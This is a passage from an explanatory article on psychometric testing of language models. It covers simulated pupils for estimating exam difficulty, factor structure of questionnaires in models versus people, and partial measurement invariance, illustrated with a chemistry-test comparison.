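Zhou and colleagues asked models to simulate 536 pupils on a test of 15 fraction problems, for which they had real pupils' answers. When they told Gemini 3.0 Flash only to predict a typical pupil's answers, the resulting difficulty ranking correlated at 0.24 with the real one. They then gave each simulated pupil a list of skills, such as being able to subtract basic fractions but not to borrow from a whole number. With skills assigned at random, the correlation rose to 0.86. Assigning them in realistic proportions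 raised it to 0.90, but the researchers had estimated those proportions from the same real answers. The 0.86 is therefore the more useful result for an exam board with no data from pupils, though it still depended on experts knowing which skills the test required.

Without such help, simulated pupils tend to be too good and too similar. In *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026), real people averaged 0.31 on a scale of computer skills, while simulated people averaged 2.72. Real people chose the lowest answer category 21.5% of the time, and models chose it 0.18% of the time. Stronger models can be worse at playing weak pupils. Zhou and colleagues report that when researchers told models to answer at different ability levels, GPT-4's accuracy followed the requested level less consistently than GPT-3.5's.

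Models also tend to underestimate how hard questions are for people. In *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs* (2026), Zhou and colleagues report that ten models did so on 1,031 questions from the ENEM, a Brazilian national test. The models estimated the questions' difficulty and didn't sit the exam, so the result is evidence about how well they judge what pupils find hard. Zhou and colleagues also warn that a model can get the average difficulty about right but rank the questions in the wrong order.

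*Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) reports similar trouble on a large reading and writing test. All the models it tested struggled to identify hard questions, and GPT 5.4 tended to rate questions as too easy. A smaller language model trained for the task did better. These findings are a reason not to let a chatbot set the difficulty of an exam, but they provide very little evidence about whether a chatbot's own exam score is comparable with a pupil's.

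### Do tests have the same structure in models?

Most research on whether a test has the same factor structure in people and models uses questionnaires about personality or attitudes. *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables* (Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg, 2024) compared people with three models on two personality questionnaires. It found that the questionnaires didn't validly measure similar traits in the models, and suggested that the models might not have such traits at all. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* did not find the five human personality factors in models' answers, partly because the models often agreed with opposite statements, such as "I am introverted" and "I am extraverted".

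*Plausible but Not Valid* (August 2026) had 37 models answer four workplace questionnaires as simulated people. Their answers reproduced the factor structure of the questions about work performance well. On a 17-question survey of engagement at work, the average congruence with people was 0.859, but randomly rearranged data averaged 0.764. Ten of the 37 models did no better than chance on this survey, including one with a congruence of 0.856. On all four questionnaires, a single general factor explained more of the shared variation in models' answers than in people's.

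Congruence should be checked against chance on exams too. The other results don't carry over well, because these questionnaires have no right answers and the models in the August study were also role-playing as other people.

*IQ Test for LLMs* (2025) applies factor analysis to ability, treating 60 models as exam candidates and 44 tasks as questions. This can show which skills go together in models, but it doesn't compare models with people. To test whether an exam has the same factor structure for both, researchers would need many different models and many people to answer the same questions. They would also need each candidate's answers to individual questions, which exam boards seldom publish.

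### Is partial invariance enough?

Perfect invariance may be too much to ask, because many tests don't achieve it between groups of people. *GYROval* (2026), which measures cultural values in models, describes a long dispute in cross-cultural research. Some researchers consider strict invariance an excessive requirement for comparing countries, while others reply that ignoring violations distorts the conclusions. The survey index behind *GYROval* fails the strict requirement across countries, and only its questions about being pro-choice appear to work the same way everywhere.

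One compromise is partial invariance, in which researchers compare the groups using only the questions that seem to work alike. The results from the chemistry test show what this can do:

| Chemistry questions | Students | Chatbots | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 22 | 71% | 76% | 5 points |
| The 10 flagged for DIF | 69% | 66% | −4 points |
| The other 12 | 73% | 85% | 12 points |

Dropping the flagged questions more than doubles the chatbots' lead, to 12 points. That may be a fairer comparison of the knowledge the remaining questions test, but it is a worse measure of chemistry as a whole. Interpreting diagrams is part of chemistry, so removing questions because chatbots struggle with them would hide a real weakness. Dropping or rewording a question like the one with "comoving" is easier to justify, because the test isn't meant to measure knowledge of unusual words.

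A tester who wants to use a subset of the questions should therefore decide what belongs in the construct before looking at the results. It is also safer to choose the questions using one set of models and then compare people with a different set. Otherwise, the tester may keep questions that seemed to work alike for people and models only by chance.

A claim about scores on a single exam doesn't require invariance. The chatbots scored 5 points more than the students on this chemistry test whether or not its questions have DIF. Invariance matters when someone extends that result to a test with different questions, or treats it as a difference in overall ability. If the tester reports the score for each type of question, readers can at least work out how a different mix of questions would affect the overall score. The model that scored 90% on recall and 50% on diagrams would get 58% on an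 exam with four-fifths diagram questions and one-fifth recall, while the average pupil would still get 50%.
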